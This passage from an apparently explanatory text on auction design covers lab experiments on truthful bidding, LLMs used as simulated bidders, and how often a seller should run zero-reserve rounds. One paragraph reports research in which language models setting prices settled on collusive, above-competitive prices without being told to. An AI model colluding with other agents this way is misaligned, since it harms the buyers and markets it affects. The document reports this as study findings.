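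*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2006) comes closest to testing whether a unique best response helps. Pairs of participants made decisions about a shared project under two procedures, and truthful reporting was a dominant strategy in both. Under the pivotal mechanism, the project either went ahead or did not, so many misreports changed nothing and there were many untruthful equilibria. Under the other procedure, the reports determined the size of the project, and the only equilibrium was truthful.

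Participants played their dominant strategy about 50% of the time under the first procedure and 81% under the second.

The second procedure is strict because every misreport changes the project's size. Suppose the size is the average of the two reports, and each person's payoff falls with the square of the distance between that size and the one she prefers. If she misreports by d, the size moves by d/2. After the payments that make truthful reporting dominant, this lowers her payoff by 2(d/2)² = d²/2, whatever the other person reports. A misreport of d in a second-price auction against one uniform rival lowers the bidder's payoff by the same amount on average.

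The result supports the case for making truthful bidding the only best response, with two reservations. The procedures differed in the shape of their payoffs as well as in their equilibria, and participants may have found one procedure's payoffs easier to read from the tables. The experiment also applied the penalty in every round, whereas a seller with γ = 0.01 applies it in one round out of a hundred, so the experiment does not show that her buyers would respond as strongly.

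### Language models as bidders

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now replace people in such experiments. In *Learning from Synthetic Laboratory*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions among GPT-4 models for less than $400. Models that reasoned step by step before bidding behaved much like human participants. They bid closer to the theoretical prediction in ascending auctions, and they tended to pay too much for an item of unknown common value, as the companies bidding for the oil field did.

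Superficial changes to the instructions, such as another language or currency, made little difference. Bids came much closer to what theory predicts when the instructions prompted a model to check whether it could gain by changing its own bid while the others kept theirs. This suggests that a seller can help by walking bidders through that comparison instead of just telling them that truthful bidding is best.

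Other wording can make the models compete less. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices for competing firms and found that the models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions changed how high the prices went, and the findings carried over to auctions. This matters to a seller whose learning rule depends on rivals' bids, because that rule fails when buyers cooperate.

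GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models bid. Newer models may recognize a second-price auction from textbooks and bid their values without working anything out. A seller who expects language models to bid should therefore test them on the exact rule she plans to announce, including the learning formula and the special rounds. She can then change one feature at a time, such as adding a bidder's own past bids to the formula that sets its reserve, and see whether the bids change.

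### What this implies for small values of γ

Zero-reserve rounds lead a buyer to bid truthfully either because she understands the announcement or because she notices what she loses by misreporting. The second depends on how often she has a loss to notice. In the two-buyer example, suppose a buyer bids zero whenever her value is below the reserve of 1/2. She misses a profitable purchase only if the round has zero reserves, her value is below 1/2 and her rival's value is lower than hers, which happens with probability γ/8.

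| γ | Seller's loss, share of revenue | Rounds per missed purchase | Missed purchases in 200 rounds | Missed purchases in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 800 | 0.25 | 1,250 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 160 | 1.25 | 6,250 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 40 | 5 | 25,000 |

At γ = 0.01, a person who bids by hand 200 times will probably never miss a purchase this way. If she does, she will find out only if the seller tells her afterwards that the round had no reserve and what the highest rival bid was. Bidding software that takes part in a million auctions has over a thousand chances to learn, as long as the rival's bids vary.

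So for people, a small γ depends almost entirely on explanation. The plainest way to explain the rule is to start with the price: "We work out a price for you from the other buyers' bids. If your bid is above it, you buy at that price." Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, call this a menu description, because it first sets out what the buyer can get and then explains how her bid determines which option she receives. Their experiment found both promise and difficulties in this approach, so a seller should use a few practice questions to check that buyers understand the rule.

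The seller can also start with a larger γ and reduce it on a date announced in advance. With γ = 0.2 for the first 200 rounds and 0.01 after that, the careless buyer misses about five purchases while still learning. The extra cost to the seller is about 3.2 in total, on an income of 0.417 a round. No experiment has tested whether people keep bidding truthfully after γ falls, so a seller who tries this should compare bids from before and after the change. If low-value bids start to bunch at zero, γ is too small for her buyers, even if the proof is sound.
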